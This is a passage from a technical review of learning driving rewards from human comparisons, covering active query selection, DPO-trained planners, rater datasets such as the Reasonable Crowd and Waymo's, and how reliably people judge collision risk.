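In a driving simulation, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them. Sadigh and colleagues also tested it with real people. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the learned rewards led to safe driving but were so alike that the resulting trajectories were almost indistinguishable.

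The method was also slow. Bıyık and Sadigh found that it took an average of 79 seconds to produce each question in a driving simulator, so 150 questions would require more than three hours of waiting. They reduced the average to 5.5 seconds by choosing questions in batches of ten. Their software generates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and selects the 200 whose answers are hardest to predict. Many of these are near-duplicates, so it repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative one until ten remain. Part of the speedup comes from generating the pairs in advance, which the slower method did not do.

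Batching can make each question less useful, because the algorithm chooses all ten before it has any of their answers. Bıyık and Sadigh proved that their method removes at least 90% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about 23 times as many questions. This bound is very pessimistic because they assumed that nine of the ten questions in each batch achieve nothing. In tests with simulated answers, batching usually needed somewhat more questions than choosing them one at a time.

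Ten people then each answered 150 questions about a car whose reward had four features: staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, although the researchers fixed the speed and used the reward only for steering.

The algorithm learned very similar weights for most of the ten people. Two differed on collisions, and the algorithm was also less certain about their weights. One of them preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near-misses and considered them acceptable if the car kept its speed. Comparisons can therefore help determine the collision weight, which recordings leave undetermined, but the result depends on people recognizing collisions when they see them.

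### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) identifies a flaw in volume removal. The algorithm looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict, but an answer can be unpredictable because the person doesn't know it either. The paper proves that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself is an optimal question by this criterion. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at some other pair.

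They proposed choosing the question with the largest expected information gain:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

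In the example with the two passengers, the algorithm assigns each answer probability 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. If a passenger picks their favourite with probability 0.9, their answer has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which leaves a gain of 0.53 bits. The table compares this question with three others.

| Question | Cautious passenger picks A | Hurried passenger picks A | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Belief in "cautious" after answer A |
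|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap or short gap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Slightly wider or slightly shorter gap | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Two identical drives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Safe drive or crash | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score, even though the third is useless and the second would need six matching answers in a row to raise the belief above 90%. The fourth scores poorly on both criteria because it is easy to answer but doesn't separate the two kinds of passenger.

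In the driving part of the user study, 15 people each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier and could tell the two options apart more often. When they later saw a drive optimised for each of the two learned rewards, they significantly preferred the one based on information gain. The follow-up to *Asking Easy Questions*, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same advantage but uses the same four test environments, so it adds little independent support.

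The researchers also let people answer "about equal". With the setting used in their simulations, a person who values both trajectories equally gives this answer 46% of the time instead of guessing. The algorithm can also assign a penalty to each question and end the session when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. In the passenger example, a second question with the same odds would provide only 0.21 bits of information after the first answer, because the algorithm's estimate is already fairly certain.

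Choosing questions by information gain can produce strange comparisons. Katz and colleagues show a pair generated this way in which the car repeatedly hits another vehicle in one trajectory and drives off the road and reverses in the other. The answer would help set the collision weight but be of little use for learning how someone likes to be driven. They therefore showed only trajectories that were optimal for some plausible set of weights, and chose pairs whose weights were both likely and far apart from each other.

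### Asking why and learning new features

When someone prefers one drive to another, the algorithm doesn't know whether the reason was the speed, the gap or the position in the lane. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question, which asked what feature was most responsible for the preference. They assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

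$$P(i \mid w) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w_i\, |f_i(A) - f_i(B)|}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people identify the right feature. If the two drives differ a lot in speed but only slightly in following distance, and the person names following distance, the algorithm learns that the weight on following distance must be large.

Ten students answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 two-part questions about a car with seven features. The researchers learned one reward from each set and showed the students how the car would drive under each reward in ten new scenes. The students chose the driving learned from the two-part questions 74% of the time. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because 20 two-part questions can yield 40 answers. A fairer comparison would have given both methods the same amount of the students' time.

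The extra question also seemed to improve the comparisons. In a pilot study, the estimated consistency of people's choices rose from 1.6 to 5.65. At 5.65, people would pick the better of two drives one point apart more than 99% of the time, compared with 83% at 1.6. People may have looked more carefully when they had to give a reason, but the algorithm had also chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

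Letting people skip the second question when they were unsure also helped in simulation. For one simulated person, the probability that the algorithm assigned to the true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016. When the researchers also built the possibility of skipping into the algorithm's model of people, which should have helped further, the probability fell to 0.003. They suspected that this more realistic model worked badly with volume removal.

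Asking people to name a feature works only if the feature is on the list. Katz and colleagues tried to learn a missing feature from the comparisons. They kept four hand-written features and added a fifth, which a small neural network computed from the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance to the other vehicle. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions. The researchers used 70 to train the network and 30 to help select the best training runs. They used a further 75 questions to test whether the reward could predict the drivers' choices.

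Prediction improved by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The optimised driving also varied more from driver to driver. With the hand-written features alone, it had been nearly identical for everyone except one participant, who had often chosen to go backwards and whose car started by reversing.

The extra feature did not improve predictions for the fifteenth driver, the only one for whom the new reward failed to produce a safe trajectory. The hand-written features had already predicted this driver's answers better than any other driver's, so there was little left to learn. The network had about 600 parameters and only 70 answers to fit them to, so it could easily have learned an accidental pattern.

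Someone still has to choose the network's inputs. The first version received the distance to the other car but not its direction, so it could not tell whether it was ahead of that car or behind it. After the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the reward for one driver showed a preference for being in front.

### Asking during the drive

The methods described so far ask all their questions before the car drives. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had the car ask questions during a simulated motorway drive. They trained it in advance for many combinations of preferred speed, lane, acceleration and following distance, and it then had to work out which one suited its passenger. In one scene, the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle in the leftmost lane and asks whether the passenger would prefer to slow down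 or overtake on the right.

The car asks the passenger a question only if the answer is likely to improve its driving by more than a set threshold. Information gain, by contrast, counts anything learned about the reward weights. On an empty road, learning a passenger's preferred following distance would provide information but would not change what the car does next.

Twenty-two people compared this method with two others, one that made queries at random and one that made them whenever the estimated value of the car's best action was uncertain.

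| Method | Average number of questions | Average difference from preferred speed | "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if the answer would improve driving | 8.2 | 7.9% | 5.4 |
| Ask if uncertain | 10.3 | 14.7% | 4.7 |
| Ask at random | 8.8 | 11.3% | 4.3 |

The speed figures cover only participants who cared more about speed than about lane. Participants rated the method significantly better than random questions, but its ratings differed significantly from those of the uncertainty-based method on only one of five measures, whether the car asked at important moments. The method also assumes that the passenger answers immediately. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in city driving, where a passenger might have only a second to look up from a phone and choose.

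### Summed reward or regret

Most of these methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. People may instead judge how well the car drove given what was possible, which amounts to comparing regret. If traffic is predictable and future reward is not discounted, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \left[R(\tau) + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward the car could still collect from a given situation, $s_0$ is where the clip starts and $s_T$ is where it ends. A clip in which the car does everything right has a regret of zero, even in a traffic jam.

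The wrong assumption can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose viewers compare two four-second clips, and the reward counts only distance. In the first clip, the car covers 20 metres in heavy traffic, the most it could have covered. In the second, it drives slowly along an open road and covers 60 metres when it could have covered 100. Suppose 80% of viewers say the first car drove better. If the algorithm assumes that viewers compare summed reward, it fits a weight of −0.035 points per metre, because most of them preferred 20 metres to 60. A planner with that reward would favour keeping the car still. If the algorithm assumes that viewers compare regret, it compares a shortfall of zero with a shortfall of 40 metres (ignoring what happens after the clips) and fits a weight of +0.035.

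Bradley Knox, who led the review of driving rewards described earlier, proposed the regret model in 2022 with several colleagues. In a simple delivery game on a grid, the model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

The driving studies avoid the worst of this problem by starting both trajectories in the same situation, which makes $V^*(s_0)$ the same for both, but the trajectories can still end in different situations. Suppose one car stays behind a lorry while another slows briefly to let a vehicle pass and then moves into a free lane. The second car may have covered less ground when the clip ends, but a viewer who sees that it is about to overtake may well prefer it. An algorithm that adds up only the reward within the clip would then underestimate how much the viewer cares about progress. Longer clips reduce the error but take more time to watch.

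Myers and colleagues avoid it differently, by assuming that people compare the total future reward each action would lead to if the car drove as well as possible afterwards. For two actions in the same situation, this is equivalent to comparing regret.

The regret model also has drawbacks. Like standard IRL, it needs repeated planning, because it has to find the best possible result for every candidate set of weights. Potential-based shaping leaves every clip's regret unchanged, so answers based on regret cannot reveal it. The model also assumes that viewers know what the car could have done, which is doubtful if the clip doesn't show what was in the next lane.

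### Training a planner on comparisons directly

The early studies learned a handful of reward weights from at most 150 answers per person. Many recent planners are large neural networks that produce a trajectory directly from camera images and have no such list of reward weights to learn. One way to use comparisons with these networks is to fit a separate reward to the comparisons, then train the network on that reward with reinforcement learning. TrajHF (2025) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to adapt a trajectory generator to different driving styles.

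Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward. Its derivation starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to collect as much reward as possible without moving far from a reference policy, usually one trained by imitation. If $o$ is what the vehicle observes, $y$ is a trajectory and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the best policy is

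$$\pi^*(y \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid o)\, e^{R(o,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how costly it is to depart from the reference policy, and $Z(o)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(o,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid o)} + \beta \log Z(o)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories belong to the same scene, so $Z(o)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give in the form used for driving:

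$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid o)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid o)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y^w$ is the preferred trajectory, $y^l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. Training raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one, starting from their probabilities under the reference policy.

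The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the preferred trajectory becomes less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 2% and the rejected one 8%. Training could move both to 4%, which doubles the first and halves the second, or both to 1%, which halves the first and divides the second by eight. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second case 8 percentage points of probability have moved to trajectories that nobody compared. Adding a term that rewards a high probability for good trajectories should counter this. Yang and colleagues describe a driving method, CSN, that combines DPO with a likelihood term.

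Training a large network with DPO requires many preference pairs. Developers can generate them from safety rules, as DriveDPO does, or from a vision-language model's judgments. *TakeAD* (2025) uses takeovers, in which an expert takes control from the policy. The expert's driving can serve as the preferred trajectory and the policy's plan as the rejected one. This concentrates the comparisons on situations that the policy handles badly.

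TakeAD repeats the process five times, each time collecting between 5,799 and 8,596 samples with the latest policy. Each round first trains the policy to imitate the original demonstrations and all the takeovers collected so far, then applies preference optimisation to the newest takeovers. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, the policy's driving score rose from 61.8 to 71.4 and its success rate from 25% to 41%. Because every round included both steps, we can't tell from these results how much the preferences added to the imitation. The number of samples fell after the first round and then stayed near 6,000. If each round covered similar driving, the later rounds did little to reduce the need for takeovers.

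### Matching one driver

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a planner to individual people. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers trained a network to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers that matched the person's recorded driving. They gave the planner these numbers as an input and used reinforcement learning to reward it for driving as that person had.

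The researchers aligned the planner with 25 of the drivers and kept five for testing. To measure success, they grouped all the drivers by style, had the planner imitate a driver, and checked how often its driving fell into that driver's group. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the planner's driving was to the driver's, from 1 to 10. The paper gives results on four drivers for both the planner and an older method that adjusts the balance between speed and comfort.

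| Driver | Used in alignment | Alignment score | Score of the older method | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 |
| D2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 |
| D3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| D4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 |

The test used three routes in each of four kinds of scenario, so 0.92 means 11 routes out of 12 and 0.83 means 10. The gap between familiar and new drivers is therefore one route. The results for new drivers are still impressive, since the planner's only information about them came from their questionnaires. But matching a driver's group is easier than matching the individual driver, and four people are a small sample.

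The planner learned from how people drove, not from people comparing trajectories, although the paper calls its method preference alignment. Many passengers want a calmer ride than that. They can adjust the style by telling the car that they are tired or late. A language model then proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review them, which brings back some of the hand-tuning. The planner's success rate was 67% when it was told to drive aggressively and 72% when it was told to drive conservatively.

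### What disappears with the reward

When a policy trained by DPO overtakes too readily, an engineer has no weight to lower and must collect new pairs that penalise the overtaking, train again and check what else has changed. Standard DPO also produces a single policy with no belief over weights to show which preferences remain uncertain, so developers need another way to choose the next question. Yang and colleagues warn that pairs without a meaningful trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety, may bring little improvement.

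Some of this loss predates DPO, since neural rewards such as Katz and colleagues' learned feature were already hard to interpret. DPO also avoids a risk of reinforcement learning on a learned reward, where trial-and-error search can find behaviour that a faulty reward overrates.

The policy still defines a reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which anyone can compute for a trajectory if the network provides probabilities. These scores can rank two trajectories in the same scene. But they leave out $\beta \log Z(o)$, which differs from scene to scene, so an engineer cannot add them up along a route and compare the totals. The engineer therefore cannot directly apply Knox and colleagues' test of whether a drive that ends in a crash scores higher than never leaving the parking space.

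## How reliable human comparisons are for judging collision risk

A reward learned from comparisons is limited by how well people recognise danger, and one of Bıyık and Sadigh's ten participants did not always recognise a collision. Larger studies show more clearly how well people judge driving from video and what mistakes they make.

### What 65 annotators agreed on

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues paid 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to compare simulated drives. The researchers, most of them at Motional, built 92 traffic scenarios that forced a trade-off between driving rules, and 576 drives through them. Annotators watched the car cross the same scenario in two ways and picked the more reasonable drive. To qualify, they needed to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and to pass a test of easy pairs. The team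 collected 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

The researchers used all the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each drive, which settled which drive in a pair was better. They trained several models to predict the better drive from how far each drive broke 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians and staying in lane. They also tested a rulebook, a set of rules in order of priority, which experts had written without seeing the votes. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, so the researchers used a small decision tree trained on the votes for those.

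| Votes for the more popular drive | Pairs | Random forest correct | Weighted sum correct | Rulebook correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 78.4% |

At least nine in ten annotators agreed on nearly half of the pairs. On about one in nine pairs, the vote was close to even and the models did little better than chance. The median annotator agreed with the final label 84.1% of the time, a slightly inflated figure because each annotator's own votes helped set the labels. The random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, came close to that rate. The hand-written rulebook did about as well as a weighted sum trained on the data.

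These averages don't show some alarming individual choices. In one pair, the car hits another vehicle in the first drive and a pedestrian in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle, but the weighted sum and the random forest both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher. About 14% of the pairs contained a collision, so the error was not simply due to a lack of crash examples. The rulebook got this pair right because it ranks hitting a pedestrian as worse than anything else.

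Helou and colleagues also report that their videos, made with an old version of their company's simulator, did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, which reduced the quality of the annotations. Some annotators may therefore have judged a crash without knowing that there had been one.

### What a vote says about harm

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the vote on the pedestrian pair converts into a difference in reward:

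$$R(\text{hits vehicle}) - R(\text{hits pedestrian}) = \ln\frac{29}{5} \approx 1.76$$

This does not measure the extra harm of hitting a pedestrian. The table shows the same conversion for two other pairs from the dataset.

| Preferred drive | Rejected drive | Vote | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a vehicle | Hits a pedestrian | 29 to 5 | 1.76 |
| Passes a pedestrian closely but slowly | Passes with more room but much faster | 33 to 1 | 3.50 |
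| Strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road | Passes very close to a vehicle on its right | 14 to 0 | Infinite |

The gap is largest for the pair on which the annotators were unanimous, although nobody was hurt in either drive. It measures how consistently people prefer one drive to the other, so it can be large even when the difference is minor. It is also imprecise, because with only 34 voters, sampling error alone would allow a gap anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.7.

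Bad pictures can produce the same vote as divided opinions. Suppose that 30% of viewers can't tell what the car hit and guess, while everyone else prefers hitting the vehicle. The expected vote is then 85% to 15%, which is almost exactly what the annotators gave. More generally, if a share $g$ of viewers guess, a direct comparison can never produce a gap larger than

$$\ln\frac{1 - g/2}{g/2}$$

With 10% guessing, the limit is 2.94 points, however terrible the crash.

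However, some disagreement reflects real differences in how people perceive risk. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, analysed an experiment in which eight people steered round obstacles that appeared ahead of a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second. Some drivers reacted only to obstacles less than about three seconds away, while the average was 4.2 seconds. Eight people are too few to show how widespread these differences are, but a Bradley–Terry fit with one shared reward would treat any such differences as noise.

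### Expert ratings at Waymo

Waymo has tried a more careful procedure. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 20-second recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Waymo has released human ratings for the 479 recordings in the validation set.

Raters first find the moment when the critical event becomes visible. Software proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters pick three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10. A trajectory starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more for several faults together. They can step through the scene and check each trajectory against the recorded movements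 of other road users, which is far more than the Mechanical Turk annotators could do.

The point scale deducts surprisingly little for safety faults. With the published deductions, a trajectory with a single safety fault would score 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. A collision will often involve a late reaction too, which would lower the score to 6, and the raters can then deduct more. But Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so separating safe trajectories from unsafe ones depends heavily on the raters' discretion.

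The Rater Feedback Score uses these ratings to grade new plans. It compares the plan's position with each rated trajectory at three and five seconds. For a trajectory with rating $s_i$, the score at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t) = s_i \times 0.1^{\max(d_i(t) - 1,\ 0)}, \qquad d_i(t) = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances between the two positions along and across the direction of travel, and each $\tau$ is a tolerance. At speeds above 11 metres per second, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink to half of that at walking pace. The final score takes the best match at each time, averages the two and never goes below 4:

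$$\text{RFS} = \max\left(4,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_i q_i(3) + \max_i q_i(5)\right]\right)$$

The leaderboard then averages the scores over 11 types of scenario, according to *MTR-VP* (2025), which describes a planner tested on it.

The score rewards a plan for resembling any well-rated trajectory, which is better than measuring its distance from the single path the car took. But it includes no collision check. Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second is about to pass a cyclist, and there are three rated trajectories. The best-rated one scores 9 and leaves 1.2 metres of room, and the other two also pass the cyclist.

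| New plan | At 3 seconds | At 5 seconds | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the best-rated trajectory | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Passes 0.9 m closer, leaving 0.3 m | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Runs 1.5 m closer at 3 seconds and hits the cyclist | 2.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Slows down and stays behind | Near 0 | Near 0 | 4 |

The plan that hits the cyclist scores higher than the one that waits, because no rated trajectory waited. Waymo's raters try to prevent this by picking varied trajectories, but three trajectories can't cover every sensible response. Because scores can't go below 4, a harmless but unusual plan can also get the same score as a disastrous one.

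Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two more weaknesses when they used the score to train a planner. A plan can drift between the two scored moments, and the planner can overfit to whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. For training, they changed the reward to score the plan at one, two, three, four and five seconds, and to blend the raters' trajectories instead of taking the best match.

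Lu and colleagues also found that the path the car had actually driven scores 8.13 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 128 trajectories from their planner raised the average to 9.14. We can't tell from the score whether those trajectories are better driving or just a better fit to the formula. (Lu and colleagues call the recorded path human-driven, but Waymo collected the recordings from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving.)

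Xu and colleagues do not report how often two raters agree. They checked that the score rises when they improve a planner in ways that ought to help, such as giving it more cameras, and it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 over three such changes. This suggests that the score moves in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether a second set of raters would have given the same points.

### How people perceive risk in videos

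Ratings of risk vary in a fairly regular way when averaged over many people. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed simulated motorway scenes to 2,164 people, who rated the most dangerous moment of each six-second clip from 0 to 10. The researchers used the 141,628 ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell within each scene. A neural network predicted these curves from the cars' movements, with a typical error of about half a point in scenes not used to train it. The regularity is partly a product of the method, since the researchers removed sets of ratings that did not fit the pattern of the whole group.

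Two clips could get similar ratings even when the danger lasted much longer in one. In one clip the car followed another closely throughout, and in a second the car ahead braked suddenly. The estimated peak risk was similar, at 5.4 and 5.1, but the average risk over the clip was 5.4 in the first and 2.8 in the second. The researchers had asked for the worst moment, so the answers left out duration. A team that asks the same question would have trouble teaching a car that ten minutes of tailgating is worse than one brief scare.

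He et al. did not compare perceived risk with the real chance of a crash, and people can agree closely and all be wrong. A study of real incidents suggests that people often miss what is about to happen. For *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected videos that drivers had posted of automated cars making errors such as weaving or braking sharply. They cut 40 of the videos 0.4 seconds before the incident, then showed each person either a cut version or a complete one.

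Only 61 of the 189 people who saw a video that stopped before the incident thought that one was coming. On a seven-point scale, people rated the risk 4.01 on average when the video stopped early and 4.61 when it showed the incident. The car drove identically in both versions up to the cut, so part of its rating depended on the outcome. The ratings also depended much more on how bad an incident would be than on how likely it was, with regression coefficients of 0.77 for danger and 0.30 for likelihood.

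The study is small, with about five usable answers per video. Something went wrong in every video, so the study can't show how often these viewers would have raised false alarms. Still, a planner mostly has to choose between trajectories that differ in how likely a crash is, and viewers gave less weight to that part of the risk.

Human comparisons of collision risk are less reliable partly because people misjudge motion. *Designing Toward Minimalism in Vehicle HMI* (2018) reports an experiment in which 960 people estimated the speed of vehicles in videos. Their estimates were within 5 mph in 57% of cases, with an average error of 7.8 mph, and were less accurate at higher speeds. At 50 mph, a 7.8 mph error changes the braking distance by roughly 30%.

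Judging time-to-collision is harder still. In a simulator, participants in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) overestimated how long faster vehicles would take to arrive. In the same study, real pedestrians stepped out with less time to spare in front of faster cars. People also largely ignore acceleration (Wessels and Oberfeld, *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, 2024). If a car is 40 metres away, moving at 10 metres per second and accelerating at 2 m/s², someone who assumes a constant speed expects it in four seconds, but it arrives in 3.1.

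Errors in human judgement can also make traffic look more dangerous than it is. *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli* reports experiments outside driving in which people mostly underestimated arrival times of 3.5 to 5 seconds. It also describes people's tendency to pull their estimates towards the average of the times they are shown, so their judgement of one clip may depend on the other clips in the batch.

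Overestimating the time left before a fast car arrives biases comparisons because it makes the faster of two drives look safer than it is, whereas an error that affects both clips equally would not affect the comparison. These experiments mostly put people in the place of a pedestrian watching a car approach, and the bias may be weaker for someone watching from above or behind. In the Reasonable Crowd, 33 of 34 annotators objected to the fast pass, so people can respond to speed when the difference is large.

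### What labellers believe about the car

Even a viewer who sees everything correctly has to imagine what the car will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car steers perfectly but worse if it might slip, so a labeller who overestimates the car's steering will recommend the short road.

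The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well and overtaking safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a quicker manoeuvre and a more careful one. People who had seen the crashes preferred the careful manoeuvre more strongly than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious one about two-thirds of the time.

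The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. After attention checks and balancing, the analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. A video of crashes might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. But people who saw the crashes also wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills.

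It is less clear whether correct beliefs lead to better policies. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent on simulated labels in a small grid world with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half of the time, it averaged −7.4 with labels that accounted for this and −8.5 with labels that assumed perfect control. When it moved at random only a tenth of the time, it did better with labels that wrongly assumed perfect control, scoring 3.1 against 1.5.

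They advise showing labellers how the current policy actually drives before asking for comparisons, and doing so again as the policy improves. The examples must be representative, because otherwise a team could get bolder or more cautious answers just by choosing which examples to show.

### Crashes too rare to appear in the clips

Suppose that raters make no mistakes at all. One policy crashes in 1 of every 10,000 clips and another in 1 of every 1,000,000. The chance that 1,000 clips of the worse policy contain at least one crash is

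$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

So perfect raters who watched 1,000 clips of each policy would see no crash from either about nine times out of ten. They would need to watch about 30,000 clips of the worse policy to have a 95% chance of seeing it crash even once. And the worse policy is a very bad driver, crashing once every 14 hours if the clips last five seconds.

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem. Suppose the worse policy, which crashes 100 times as often, is a little quicker, and 60% of viewers prefer it whenever neither car crashes. Even if everyone who sees it crash prefers the other policy, it still wins 59.99% of the comparisons. A million more comparisons would only make that figure more precise, and a policy trained on them would learn to drive like the worse one.

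A reward with a separate collision term can do better, but votes cannot determine how large the crash penalty should be. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a drive that 60% of viewers prefer scores 0.41 points higher than the alternative. A planner that maximises average reward would give up that benefit to avoid the extra crashes only if the penalty for a crash were about 4,100 points. Yet if 999 of 1,000 viewers reject a drive because it crashes, the model gives a gap of only 6.9 points.

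Near-misses are more common than crashes, so raters could look for near-misses instead. This might show which of two policies is more likely to crash, if near-misses and crashes have the same causes. But a policy that drives smoothly and fails to detect overturned lorries may have no near-misses before it hits one, and raters don't reliably notice danger that doesn't end in a crash.

### Which remedies help

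Better displays are the easiest improvement. A simulator already calculates whether two vehicles touched, so it can mark every collision on the screen, which alone would have prevented the confusion in the Reasonable Crowd. In virtual reality, Wessels and Oberfeld found that a signal showing only whether an approaching car was accelerating reduced errors in judging when it would arrive. Practice seems to help less. *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* reports that telling people their error after each attempt did not correct it. Displays can only help so much, because once the screen shows the exact time-to-collision, the rater is mostly judging a number that the planner could use directly.

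Experts know the traffic rules and can spend longer on each scene, as Waymo's raters do, but hindsight can still bias their judgments. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 doctors who supervise trainees graded decisions in written cases. They gave the same decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Grading medical decisions is very different from rating trajectories, but Waymo's raters also see how the traffic moved after the critical moment. Paying a second expert to rate the same scenes independently would be cheap, and the rate of agreement could then be published.

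Simulation can estimate how often a drive would lead to a crash, which viewers can't see. Software can continue each drive hundreds of times, with the car ahead braking harder or a pedestrian stepping out sooner, and count the crashes. Raters should see how many of the runs ended in a crash, because showing them just one ending would invite the hindsight bias found in both the incident videos and the medical cases. Even then, people who pay more attention to severity than to likelihood may treat one crash in 1,000 runs much like one in 100. It seems better to use the simulator to estimate the frequency, and to have a company or regulator openly choose and defend how heavily the reward penalizes a crash. The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. In the Reasonable Crowd, for instance, other road users did not react to the car at all.

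The remaining option is to ask people about style but not risk. Fixed checks would first remove the trajectories that are too dangerous, and people would compare the rest. Human judgments are most useful here, since only people can say whether a lane change felt abrupt, and a mistake makes the ride less comfortable but doesn't kill anyone. But many choices affect both style and risk. A shorter gap to the car ahead feels brisk to some passengers, but it also leaves less time to brake. An engineer therefore has to set the range of acceptable gaps before asking people which they prefer.

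Human comparisons are still useful for questions of risk because they can show engineers where a safety margin annoys people for no apparent benefit. In one Reasonable Crowd pair, the rulebook penalised a car for passing too close to a pedestrian who was off the road. All 14 annotators preferred that drive to one that changed lanes to leave more room, and the researchers concluded that the required distance might be too strict. Before reducing such a margin, engineers would still need crash data or simulation to find out whether it makes driving safer.

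## Using a vision-language model as the judge

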